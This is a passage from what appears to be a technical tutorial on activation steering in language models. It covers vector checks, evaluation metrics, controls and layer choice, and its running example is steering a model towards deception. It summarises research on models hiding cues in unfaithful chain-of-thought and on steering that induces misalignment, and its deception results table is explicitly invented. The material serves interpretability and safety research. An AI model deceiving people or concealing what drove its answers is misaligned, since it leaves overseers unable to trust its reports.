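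The method also can't remove a confound. If the deceptive texts are consistently longer, features related to length will differ strongly between the groups, and step 2 will keep them.

### Why a good detector may not steer

Marks and Tegmark found that in real models, too, vectors that detect a concept about equally well can differ in how strongly they steer. They computed vectors from true and false statements about cities, then added them to the activations of false statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'." They measured how far this moved the model towards labelling the statement as true, with 0 meaning no effect and 1 meaning as much confidence as for a true statement. In LLaMA-2-13B, the logistic-regression vector scored 0.13 and the mean difference 0.77, even though the two classified such statements about equally well. In the 70B model, they scored almost the same,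 at 0.55 and 0.58.

A vector that steers towards truth may not represent truth. Marks and Tegmark computed a mean-difference vector from non-factual text that ended in a likely or an unlikely word. It scored 0.70 at steering the 13B model towards truth, possibly because true translations are also more predictable than false ones.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. The researchers asked Gemma 2 2B questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two perfectly. The mean difference between the invented and real cases did too, but adding it made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

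One likely reason is that these pairs differ in the model's input rather than its behavior. A direction that represents unfamiliar names doesn't necessarily represent admitting ignorance. Likewise, a probe that catches lies may be detecting that the model recognizes a statement as false, and adding the probe's direction won't necessarily make the model lie.

Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the model's output weights by subtracting the weights for words such as "Yes" and "The" from those for words such as "No" and "cannot". Its cosine similarity with the mean difference was −0.06. A second detector, built from output weights for cautious and confident opening words, had a similarity of 0.12 with the refusal direction and 0.11 with the first detector. Many almost perpendicular directions can therefore separate the same texts, and a researcher who finds one cannot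 assume that the model uses it to choose its next word. For "Norlandia", the model's late layers predicted "Nor", the start of the name, with about 99% probability, and removing the detection direction barely changed that probability.

Sometimes one direction can both detect a behaviour and control it. The same model always wrapped data in code-formatting marks. A direction computed from the output weights for the two possible opening symbols detected the marks and removed them from every answer. But a vector computed from activations with and without the marks was nearly perpendicular to that direction, so the angle between a detector and a steering vector can't predict whether a behaviour is steerable.

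As a partial fix, Galeone and colleagues rotated their second detector 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. On questions with subtle inventions, such as made-up treaties, refusals rose from 13% without steering to 60% with the rotated detector, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions. It isn't clear how much the rotation contributed, because this test didn't include the unrotated detector. In an earlier test with 20 invented items, the model refused 85% with the unrotated detector and 90% with the rotated one.

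Correcting a false answer may be harder than refusing to give one. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) steered seven models along directions from hallucination probes, at six strengths each, and none of the 42 combinations corrected any wrong answers. The directions may accompany hallucination without causing it, or the steering, which changed one layer at one position, may have been badly tuned. The models had between 117 million and 7 billion parameters, so some may not have known the right answers.

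Measuring success with the probe itself makes this problem easy to miss. *RAPTOR* (2026) counts steering as successful when the probe's probability goes above 0.9999 or below 0.0001, and reports near-perfect results. But adding enough of a probe's direction will always move that probability, whatever happens to the text.

### Checks before steering

A few inexpensive checks can reveal a bad vector before anyone runs the steered model.

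**Separation on held-out pairs.** The researcher sets some pairs aside, computes the vector from the rest, and checks how often the positive text in each held-out pair scores higher along the vector than the negative one. A rate of about half is no better than chance. Pairs from the same template share its confounds, so holding out a whole template or topic is a better test. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and tested them on statements about numbers and translations. Adding negated statements to the training data improved the results, perhaps because a probe trained only on sentences like "Beijing is in China" can succeed by detecting that two words belong together. Galeone and colleagues' results show that a vector can pass this check and still fail to steer.

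**Stability under resampling.** The researcher draws a new set of pairs at random from the originals, allowing repeats, recomputes the vector and measures its cosine similarity with the first one. Repeating this many times shows how much the vector depends on particular pairs. The two-dimensional example would fail this test because leaving out pair 1 changes the mean difference from (2, 0) to about (0.67, −1.33), which still adds deception but also makes the answer much shorter. A stable vector can still be wrong, because resampling can't detect a confound present in every pair.

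*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for describing an activation in words. The method trains two copies of a language model together. One copy writes a description of an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The rebuilt activations captured 60–80% of the variation in the originals. Neuronpedia's public website *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers the tool for two open models, a Llama model at layer 53 and a Gemma model at layer 41.

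The descriptions often contain false details, such as naming a particular king when the text is only about his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend reading them for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens. A steering vector has no neighbouring tokens, but a researcher can generate several descriptions of it and look for what they share.

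The same tool can produce a steering vector without contrast pairs. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to end a couplet with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the tool's description of the model's activation to mention a mouse, rebuilt an activation from each version of the description, and took the difference. Adding this difference to the model's activations changed the rhyme about half the time.

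**Example texts.** De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, trained a model to write texts whose activations point in a given direction. Anyone can check such a text by running the original model on it and measuring the cosine similarity between its activations and the direction, which isn't possible with a description of the direction.

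They tested this on Qwen3.6-27B with 334 mean-difference vectors, each computed from 48 positive and 48 negative texts. A judge model read eight of the generated texts and picked the concept from ten candidates. It was right 95.8% of the time, compared with 92.8% for natural language autoencoders and 61.4% for the best-matching passages from a 10-million-token collection of web text. On another 119 vectors, which De Schamphelaere and colleagues trained by gradient descent instead of averaging, the judge was right 83.7% of the time with the generated texts and 85.7% with the autoencoders.

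Finding a confound is harder than choosing from ten candidates, since a judge could correctly pick "deception" for a vector that also encodes salesmanship. A researcher checking a deception vector would have to look for what else the generated texts share, such as every liar selling something. Some confounds may not show up at all. When De Schamphelaere and colleagues gave the tool individual features from a sparse autoencoder, it failed to activate 29% of features related to lists and tables, but only 0.1% of those related to topics. The tool may therefore be better at revealing differences in subject matter than in layout.

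## Measuring the effect on behaviour and on output quality

Checking a vector in advance can suggest what it encodes, but researchers have to run the steered model to find out what the vector does to the text. They need at least two scores, one for how strongly the text shows the concept and one for how good the text is. If they used only the quality score, they would usually choose not to steer at all, and if they used only the concept score, they might choose a setting that produces broken text.

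Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, scored model-written texts by how close their meaning was to the word "carrot". A text that correctly called the carrot a good source of beta-carotene scored 0.54, lower than the 0.60 for one that went "Carrots are carrot, carrots are carrot" and continued in the same way.

### Answer-letter probabilities

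The easiest way to measure behaviour is to ask a multiple-choice question and read the probability the model assigns to each answer letter. Panickssery and colleagues averaged the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, with and without steering. This method needs no judge and detects small changes.

Other researchers use the logit difference. Logits are the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Suppose A is the deceptive answer, and the unsteered model gives A a probability of 0.2 and B 0.6. The logit difference is ln(0.2/0.6), or about −1.1. After strong steering, A has a probability of 0.003 and B has 0.001, so the difference is about +1.1. This looks like a complete reversal even though the model now gives a probability of 99.6% to tokens that don't answer the question.

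Even when the answer letters stay probable, a multiple-choice result may not carry over to ordinary writing. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* (2024), Pres, Ruis and colleagues steered Llama 2 7B Chat towards corrigibility, then asked it to authorise a change to a more formal tone. The model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" when the question listed the options, but when they removed the options, it replied that it could not change its tone "without proper authorization".

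A single answer can also mislead. Pres and colleagues steered the model towards myopia, a preference for immediate rewards, and offered it a car now or a better one in a year. It chose to wait, but at the word that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 0.39. Another run could easily have gone the other way, so this answer alone doesn't show that the steering failed.

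Pres and colleagues proposed a different test using 50 open-ended questions per behaviour. GPT-4 wrote one answer that showed the behaviour and one that didn't, and they measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. On the quarter of examples where the unsteered model leaned furthest from the behaviour, the myopia vector lowered the rescaled log-likelihood of the far-sighted answers by 0.05, but it also lowered that of the myopic answers by 0.02. Judged only by the gap between the two, this would be a success. The corrigibility vector also made the unwanted answers less likely without making the corrigible ones more likely. They concluded that some steering methods were less effective than earlier evaluations had suggested. A weakness of their test is that Llama 2 might never write the answers that GPT-4 wrote for it.

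### Judge scores and how to combine them

Most recent studies have a judge model score the steered answers. *Steerable by Design* (2026) uses the rubric from AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods. The judge gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for whether it is about the concept, addresses the instruction, and is coherent English.

Unlike a keyword search, a judge can score abstract concepts and detect broken sentences, but its scores depend on the rubric. If the rubric scores whether an answer is about deception, an honest essay about famous liars would get a 2. To measure deception, the rubric must define the score by whether the answer deceives, and the judge needs to see the relevant facts, such as the station clerk's timetable.

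Researchers then have to weigh the scores against each other. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) takes the plain average of a concept score and a coherence score, both out of 100, where coherence also covers grammar and staying on task. Under this rule, gibberish full of the concept (100 and 0) ties with a readable answer that shows the concept moderately (50 and 50). The harmonic mean avoids this:

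harmonic mean = 2 × concept × quality / (concept + quality)

The harmonic mean gives the gibberish 0 and the readable answer 50, which is why *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses it to combine concept, instruction and fluency scores.

The combined score also depends on whether the harmonic mean is taken before or after averaging across answers. Suppose half of a model's answers address the question in broken English (2 for instruction, 0 for fluency), and the other half are fluent but off topic (0 for instruction, 2 for fluency). Both averages are 1, so their harmonic mean is 1, even though no answer is usable. *Steerable by Design* computes the harmonic mean of instruction and fluency for each answer and then averages the results, which would give 0 in this example.

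Researchers can also keep the scores separate and compare methods at the same quality. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) adjusts each method's coefficient until average coherence is about 80 out of 100, then compares how strongly the answers show the trait. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports the highest concept score a method reaches while fluency and relevance both stay above 85%. These comparisons prevent a method from ranking higher at the expense of text quality, but the ranking may depend on the chosen threshold.

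### Perplexity

Perplexity is a cheap automatic measure of quality. A second model, or the same model without steering, reads the steered text and gives a probability p to each of its N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln p)

If every token has a probability of 0.1, the perplexity is 10. Garbled text usually has a high perplexity because the next word is hard to guess.

Perplexity can be low for bad text because repetition is easy to predict. In a 100-token answer that starts to loop after the tenth token, the first ten tokens might have a probability of 0.05 each and the other 90 a probability of 0.9. The perplexity would then be about 1.5, which would suggest excellent writing. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) reported that perplexity didn't match the coherence of steered text and suggested repetition as the reason. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations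 in Small Language Models* (2026), a tenfold increase in steering strength reduced the perplexity of a small Gemma model's text from 60.5 to 19.6 because the model had started to repeat words such as "contentment".

Partial collapse is harder to spot. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) steered Qwen3-1.7B towards formality. The steered text had only 1.15 times the perplexity of unsteered text, yet one answer in ten had fallen into a loop such as "singular and singularly singular". Scoring the text with an independent Llama model gave nearly the same ratio, 1.13, so the low figure wasn't due to Qwen scoring its own text.

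Good writing can also have a high perplexity. Macocco and colleagues measured a perplexity of 4.3 for the looping carrot text and 50.3 for the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" Across 48 combinations of model and method, they found a rank correlation of 0 between perplexity and a judge's fluency scores. Deception complicates this further, because a false statement may be less predictable than a true one even if both are equally well written.

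Researchers can also measure how well the steered model predicts ordinary text. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* did this with WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The researcher subtracted a vector for instructed fabrication, computed from the tokens of the model's responses. Perplexity was 8.0 at a strength of 0.5, 48 at 1 and 276 at 1.5. Repetitive output can't lower the perplexity in this test, because the text is fixed, but the test doesn't show what the steered model would write.

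### Repetition rates

Counting repeated words catches the loops that perplexity misses. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so "the cat sat on the mat" scores 5/6. Distinct-2 does the same with pairs of neighbouring words. In experiments by Macocco and colleagues, the type-token ratio had a rank correlation of 0.81 with judged fluency, the highest of their automatic measures. Pletenev discards a steering setting if more than 5% of the answers are either empty or so repetitive that fewer than half of their four-word sequences are unique.

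These ratios fall as texts get longer, so the texts compared should have similar lengths. Simple language also scores lower because it uses a smaller vocabulary. The ratios don't detect nonsense that doesn't repeat, so the earlier answer about salt, Lima and seventeen sixes would score well. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the type-token ratio will remain useful if future steering methods damage text in subtler ways than repetition.

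### Capability benchmarks

Benchmarks such as MMLU can show whether steering has made the model lose some of its knowledge. But a multiple-choice test only requires the model to pick an answer, so it can't reveal damage that builds up over a long answer, and the model's writing can become less coherent while its scores stay the same. Macocco and colleagues add that recognising facts has little to do with the usual goals of steering, such as changing the style.

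### Diversity across outputs

A model that writes the same good answer every time can get a perfect score on all the quality measures described so far. For example, a model steered towards deception might explain every broken promise with a dead phone battery. Each excuse would be fluent and coherent, so only comparing many answers would reveal the repetition.

Safety classifiers need examples of bad answers to learn from, and well-trained models rarely produce them. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues, 2026) studied steering as a way to generate these examples. The researchers steered two OLMo-2 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, towards sycophancy, toxicity, hallucination and unfaithfulness to a source document. They measured diversity across answers by compressing them together, since a set with many shared phrases compresses to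 a smaller file.

Diversity across answers fell as steering got stronger in seven of the eight combinations of model and behaviour. Diversity within single answers fell less, so checking answers one at a time would have missed much of the change.

They then replaced the real bad examples in a classifier's training data with steered ones from the 7B model, and tested the classifier on real text. The score was AUROC, the chance that the classifier rates a random bad example above a random good one, where guessing gives 0.5. For unfaithfulness, the results with a plain mean-difference vector applied at every layer were:

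| Source of the bad examples | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Real examples | 0.768 |
| Prompting | 0.620 |
| Steering, strength 0.4 | 0.693 |
| Steering, strength 0.7 | 0.605 |
| Steering, strength 1.0 | 0.569 |

Across all behaviours and settings, steered data beat prompted data in only 41 of 136 runs. The best steered run beat the prompted run for three of the four behaviours, but this comparison favours steering because it takes the best of at least 28 steered runs against a single prompted one.

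More successful steering didn't make better training data. The correlation between the judge's success score and AUROC was −0.57 for unfaithfulness and −0.41 for sycophancy. Deshpande and colleagues recommend choosing settings by the harmonic mean of success, coherence and diversity. For unfaithfulness, the harmonic mean of success and coherence had a correlation of −0.05 with AUROC, and adding the diversity of four-word phrases raised it to 0.27. When they steered at only one layer, the correlation for the three-part score was about 0.64. But in the main unfaithfulness runs, coherence alone predicted AUROC better (0.60) than any combined score, so the evidence for this formula is modest, and weaker than the evidence for the fall in diversity.

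### Controls

A steered model's score is hard to interpret without the unsteered model's score. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, a mean-difference vector raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 66.9 to 75.2 out of 100 on personality traits and from 16.5 to 58.6 on emotions. Steering therefore had a far larger effect on emotions, even though the steered score was lower.

A random-vector control shows how much of the effect comes from changing the activations in any direction. The researcher draws a random direction, gives it the same length as the steering vector and adds it at the same layer. Pletenev used vectors 0.4 times as long as the activation. On Llama-3.2-1B, the random vector doubled the perplexity of the text, while the formality vector raised it by 23% and the sentiment vector tripled it. On Qwen3-1.7B, the random vector raised perplexity more than 5,000-fold,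 while the formality vector lowered it. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, random vectors left perplexity near normal, while the deception vectors greatly increased it.

Random vectors can do more or less damage than meaningful ones, so researchers have to run the control on their own model. They should also use several random directions, because a single one may be unusually harmful or harmless. The control also matters for the concept score, because random vectors have sometimes suppressed deception.

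Comparing steering with a prompt that asks for the same behaviour shows whether steering is worth the effort. On AxBench concepts, *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* reports a combined score for Llama of 0.16 out of 2 without steering, 0.78 with the best steering method and 0.97 with a short prompt. A careless prompt would make steering look better than it is, so it is worth putting some effort into the prompt too.

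Finally, researchers should check the judge's scores against human ratings. Macocco and colleagues scored 1,200 outputs themselves, without knowing which method had produced each one, and measured their agreement with the judge using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the instruction. Much of the disagreement on instructions arose because a model asked to "explain a belief" would define the word "belief", which the judge accepted and the human raters marked down. Researchers can use disagreements like this to fix the rubric.

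### A study of steered summaries

Summaries are a good test because the source text shows which facts the model should have kept. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) steered 13 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, as the models summarised chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The researchers computed mean-difference vectors for sentiment, toxicity, readability and topic, mostly from 100 contrast pairs each, and applied them at strengths from −5 to 5. They usually tested each setting on 250 source texts.

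They used perplexity and Distinct-2 to score the quality of each summary by itself. They also compared it with a human-written summary, using ROUGE, which counts shared words and phrases, and BERTScore, which compares meaning. Successful steering can lower these last two scores, because a more cheerful summary will resemble a neutral reference less.

Steering changed sentiment, readability and topic as intended. Toxicity changed little until the steering strength reached about 2, probably because the models' safety training discouraged it, and by then the quality of the text was deteriorating. At a strength of 5, a small Llama model asked to summarise an article on energy bills just repeated one swear word, which an evaluation using only a toxicity classifier could have counted as a success.

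To check their automatic measures, Braun and colleagues had GPT-5 mini judge summaries steered for readability, on scales from 0 to 1:

| Strength | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
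| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.44 |

The summaries were already about as simple as they would get at a steering strength of 0.5. Raising it to 1.5 only lowered the fluency score, by almost a third.

Braun and colleagues describe two stages of decline in output quality as steering strength rises. The model first invents facts that suit the steered property. For example, given an article that reported criticism of Finnair over its flights across Ukraine, a model steered towards positive sentiment wrote that people had praised the airline. At higher strengths, the model repeats words associated with the vector. The first stage is harder to detect because the sentences still read well.

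They also counted contradictions of the source by hand in 25 summaries per setting. For Llama-3.2-1B, the count rose from 4 without steering to 9 with positive sentiment steering at a strength of 1.5, and to 10 with negative. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from 1 to 4 with positive steering and to 3 with negative. Readability steering had a smaller effect on both models. These counts are small, but they fit the pattern that steering reduced output quality less in larger models.

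Prompting barely affected quality. On news articles, prompting Llama 1B to emphasise the positive raised average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Steering raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2, but quality suffers at the higher strength. Steering's advantage was mostly limited to small models, because larger ones followed prompts well enough to match it.

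Combining prompting with steering had the largest effect. With a matching prompt, Gemma 12B reached a sentiment of about ±0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5, whereas steering alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At equal strength, the combination could damage the text more than steering alone. It still offered the best overall trade-off between effect and text quality because it needed much weaker steering.

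### Reading a results table

The numbers below are invented. They are for a model steered towards deception, with the random vectors scaled to the same length as the steering vector.

| Condition | Deception (0–100) | Coherence (0–100) | Perplexity of the text | Distinct-2 | Benchmark | Similarity between answers (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 6 | 94 | 9 | 0.93 | 68% | 0.20 |
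| Prompt asking for deception | 71 | 92 | 10 | 0.92 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Vector, α = 1 | 22 | 91 | 10 | 0.92 | 66% | 0.24 |
| Vector, α = 2 | 58 | 80 | 12 | 0.88 | 55% | 0.47 |
| Vector, α = 4 | 83 | 19 | 4 | 0.31 | 27% | 0.85 |
| Random, α = 2 | 19 | 85 | 13 | 0.90 | 65% | 0.21 |
| Random, α = 4 | 31 | 15 | 310 | 0.88 | 26% | 0.18 |

The vector at α = 4 has the highest deception score and the lowest perplexity, but its coherence and Distinct-2 scores show that its answers are mostly repetition. The random vector at α = 4 also ruins the text, but the resulting nonsense is varied, so it can be detected from perplexity but not from Distinct-2.

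The vector works best at α = 2, where the harmonic mean of deception and coherence is 67, compared with 35 at α = 1 and 31 at α = 4. At α = 2, deception is 52 points higher than without steering. The random vector accounts for 13 of those points, and the other 39 come from the vector's direction. Coherence falls by 14 points, 9 of which the random vector also causes, so most of the loss comes from the size of the added vector.

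The benchmark scores are harder to interpret. A prompt doesn't remove knowledge, so the prompted model's 41% probably reflects deception rather than lost ability. Deception may also explain some of the vector's fall to 55%. The similarity of 0.47 at α = 2 makes it worth reading the answers side by side to check whether the model is repeating the same false answer. The prompt produces more deception, better text and more varied answers than this vector, so it is the better choice for anyone who only wants deceptive answers.

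Suppose two people then read a sample of the answers and find that the judge gave high deception scores to pushy but truthful sales talk. The researcher would have to correct the rubric and rescore every row, because the same mistake could also have inflated the results for the prompt and the random vectors.

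## Choosing where in the model to steer

A researcher can use scores of steered text to decide where to add the vector. The main decision is which layer to steer. The researcher must also choose which tokens to steer, and whether to change the whole residual stream or only one component of a layer.

### A layer sweep

The standard way to choose a layer is to test all of them, or an evenly spaced sample:

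1. Compute a separate vector at each layer from the same contrast pairs.
2. Add each vector at its own layer, at several coefficients, while the model answers held-out prompts.
3. Score every answer for the concept and for quality.
4. Discard every combination of layer and coefficient whose quality is below a floor, which the researcher sets in advance.
5. Keep the remaining combination with the highest concept score.
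6. Test that combination on fresh prompts, because the winner among hundreds of combinations probably owes part of its score to luck.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes a sweep over all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B. Steered answers had to be at least 90% as coherent as those the unsteered model gave when instructed to behave well. Honesty steering worked best near layer 26 and compassion steering at layer 29. Just past layer 30, high coefficients made the compassion answers much less coherent, so choosing a slightly later layer could have ruined the result.

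A full sweep of 80 layers at five coefficients on the 112 honesty prompts requires generating 44,800 answers and scoring each one with a judge model. Many researchers save effort by using one fixed layer for every concept, but *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* argues that this can make a steerable concept look unsteerable. Some concepts can be steered across a wide range of layers and coefficients, while for others a slightly wrong setting lowers the score steeply.

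The same paper offers a way to shorten the search. At each layer, the researcher subtracts the activations of one prompt in each contrast pair from those of the other at the last prompt token, then averages the cosine similarity between all of these differences. Steering tends to work well at layers where this average is high. Searching only the 15 layers with the highest averages cut the number of trials needed to get within 5% of the best score by 39.8% on average, across three model families.

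The best layer may also differ between prompts. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a small network to predict, for each prompt, which layers to steer and how many.

### Why middle layers often work best

The usual explanation for steering in the middle layers is that early layers are still processing words and syntax, so the model has not yet formed a direction for an abstract concept. By the late layers, the model is already settling on the next word, so little computation remains for steering to change the answer. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) steers at layer 40 for this reason, leaving half the network to act on the change.

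The honesty and compassion sweeps fit this explanation, since steering worked poorly at very early and very late layers for both traits. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports better results in Llama-3.3-70B at layer 33 than at layer 50, and suggests that the earlier layer leaves more computation to process the change. However, the researchers proposed this idea after seeing which layer worked better, and did not test it.

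*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) shows more directly what late steering does. It trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning, and in Qwen2.5-Math-7B the last-layer vector mostly made the model more likely to begin its answer with "To". This closed more than half of the gap between the original model and a fully trained one. A late vector can therefore have a large effect, but it works by promoting particular words, which would be a poor way to produce deception. For example, a vector that promotes the word "nine" makes the station clerk lie when the timetable shows eight, but tell the truth when it shows nine.

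Late layers can be the better choice when the goal is to make the model output a particular word. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) studied prompts with a one-word answer, such as "Paris is the capital of". Billa applied the model's output weights to the activations at each layer to see which word the model would choose if it stopped there. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, the correct answer never ranked first before layer 16, and it emerged between layers 18 and 24. Steering answers from "London" to "Paris" had no effect at the middle layer but worked at layer 22. In a small Llama model, steering refusal did work at the middle layer.

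Across the 26 layers, the accuracy of these early readings had a rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.87 with the effect of steering, depending on the type of question. Part of this correlation arises because accuracy and the effect of steering both increase with depth. After adjusting for depth, the overall correlation was 0.51.

Billa measured success by the probability of a single next word, which favours layers close to the output. Deception has to shape a whole answer and depends on the information available to the model, so it probably has more in common with refusal than with naming a capital. The middle layers are therefore a sensible place to start when testing where to steer for deception. The evidence for the usual explanation is mostly indirect, because most of these experiments show where steering works but not what the layers were computing.

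### Choosing a layer with a probe

Training a probe at every layer and steering where the probe does best takes less compute than a sweep. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) chose layers this way in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*. A chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer, and it is unfaithful if it leaves out something that influenced the answer. The researchers added a cue, such as a Stanford professor's support for a wrong option, to multiple-choice questions. Models often picked that option without mentioning the cue. The steering vector was the mean difference in activations between responses that mentioned the cue and those that didn't.

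The chosen layers varied widely. For Gemma-3 12B, the largest of the three models, the results on three question sets were:

| Questions | Cue | Chosen layer | Change in share of responses mentioning the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Professor's opinion | 15 | +0.06 |
| GPQA | Answer in metadata | 12 | +0.04 |
| GPQA | Hint about the grader | 7 | +0.01 |
| GPQA | Unethical insider tip | 41 | +0.18 |
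| BBH | Professor's opinion | 3 | +0.10 |
| MMLU | Professor's opinion | 10 | +0.26 |

These numbers don't show that the best layer really moves between 3 and 41. The probes had thousands of inputs and often only a few hundred training examples, so they all classified their training data perfectly. On new GPQA examples they scored only 0.61 to 0.70, where guessing gives 0.5, and higher probe scores did not come with larger steering effects. Nguyen and colleagues also tested each vector only at its chosen layer, so they can't separate the effect of the layer from that of the cue or the questions.

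The layer seemed to affect which vectors resembled each other. On Gemma-3 12B, the GPQA vectors for the professor, metadata and insider-tip cues had cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82, even though they came from layers as far apart as 12 and 41. The grader vector, from layer 7, had slightly negative similarities with all three. The professor vectors from GPQA and MMLU had a similarity of 0.78, while the one from BBH, at layer 3, had similarities of only 0.15 and 0.04 with them.

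When the researchers built vectors from templated responses at a single layer halfway through the model, the vectors for the four cues had an average similarity of 0.88, and the grader vector no longer stood out. The original grader vector may therefore have differed because it came from an early layer, although the templates could also have made the new vectors more alike.

Vectors could point in different directions and still have similar effects. The BBH vector also worked on MMLU questions. Vectors trained by gradient descent were nearly perpendicular to the mean-difference vectors but about as effective. The size of the effect depended mainly on the test questions and cue, and hardly at all on those used to build the vector.

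Steering was reliable only on Gemma-3 12B. On MMLU, it reduced the share of that model's cue-following responses that hid the cue from 31% to 5%, while the model followed the cue about as often (32% without steering and 35% with it). Across the GPQA tests, steering typically raised the share of responses that looped or became incoherent by a few percentage points. A single judge model assigned all of these labels, and nobody checked it against human ratings.

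### Why each layer needs its own coefficient

A coefficient that works at one layer may do nothing at another, or make the output incoherent. Each layer adds to the residual stream, so activations usually get longer with depth. If a token's activation has length 20 at layer 10 and 100 at layer 40, adding a vector of length 10 changes it by half its length at layer 10 but only a tenth at layer 40. Mean-difference vectors also tend to get longer with depth, but not necessarily at the same rate.

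Later layers may also amplify a change more when it is added at some layers than at others. To measure this, Billa added random vectors 1% as long as the activation at each layer and recorded how much the model's output changed. Layers where the output changed more were generally worse for steering, but this sensitivity also varies with depth, so depth could explain some of the relationship.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* scales each layer's vector so that a coefficient of 1 equals the average gap between the positive and negative texts at that layer. This makes coefficients easier to compare across layers, but the same coefficient can still do more damage at one layer than at another, so a sweep has to test several coefficients at every layer.

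### Steering several layers at once

Vectors added at different layers accumulate because the residual stream is a running sum. If a researcher adds vectors of length 1 at k layers with coefficient α, and the model does not remove or amplify them, the total change is:

α × (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₖ)

If a steering vector of length α is added at each of k layers, the sum of the vectors has length kα if they all point the same way and √k × α if they are at right angles to each other. With 16 layers and α = 1, the total length is 16 in the first case and 4 in the second.

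Adding mean-difference vectors at several layers also counts the same difference more than once. Suppose deceptive texts differ from honest ones by 1 unit at layer 10, 2 at layer 11 and 3 at layer 12, because each layer adds one unit. Adding all three vectors shifts the activation at layer 12 by 6 units, twice the difference between honest and deceptive texts at that layer.

*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) identifies a further problem. Every vector comes from unsteered activations, but applying the first one shifts the activations that later layers receive, so the later vectors may no longer point towards the intended trait.

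Steering many layers together can make coherence collapse quickly as the coefficient rises. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) steered the first 16 layers of Qwen3.5-27B together and counted how many of 313 answers scored above 50 out of 100 for coherence. All 313 did at a coefficient of 1, but only 63 did at a coefficient of 3, and 4 at a coefficient of 5.

Steering several layers at once is not always worthwhile, even with a lower coefficient. *CircuitSteer* (2026) compares two ways of steering the same set of layers. With ordinary mean-difference vectors, steering more layers did not strengthen the effect, and perplexity worsened sharply. The paper's own method uses sparse autoencoder features whose directions line up from layer to layer. With this method, the effect grew as more layers were steered, while perplexity stayed close to normal.

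Steering all layers at once doesn't help every model, even when researchers derive the vectors for all layers together. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives such vectors from changes in a model's weights. Compared with steering one layer, steering all of them raised average adherence to the target behaviours from 64.7% to 81.2% on a Qwen model, barely changed it on Gemma (32.0% to 34.3%), and lowered it on Mistral (42.5% to 35.4%).

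Researchers who want two traits at once can put both vectors at one layer or use a different layer for each. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* reports that every combination tested weakened the traits by at least 15%. Combining vectors of equal length gave more coherent text, and the paper suggests that vectors at separate layers amplify each other. But the methods also differed in how they scaled the vectors, so the layers may not be the cause.

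### Which tokens to steer

The researcher can add the vector to every token, only to the tokens of the response, or only to the last token of the prompt. Steering the last prompt token directly affects the first token of the response. It can also affect later tokens through attention, though they don't receive the vector themselves. Steering the response adds the vector to each new token and leaves the prompt's activations unchanged. Steering every token also changes how the model represents the prompt.

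The honesty and compassion experiments compared steering all tokens with steering only the response. Llama-3.3-70B had a system prompt telling it to be dishonest or dismissive, and the researchers tried to counteract this by adding a fixed vector. At the best settings they selected for each, *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* gives these scores out of 100:

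| Condition | Honesty | Coherence | Compassion | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions, no steering | 24 | 94 | 25 | 88 |
| Harmful instructions, response steered | 38 | 91 | 62 | 93 |
| Harmful instructions, all tokens steered | 75 | 89 | 78 | 87 |
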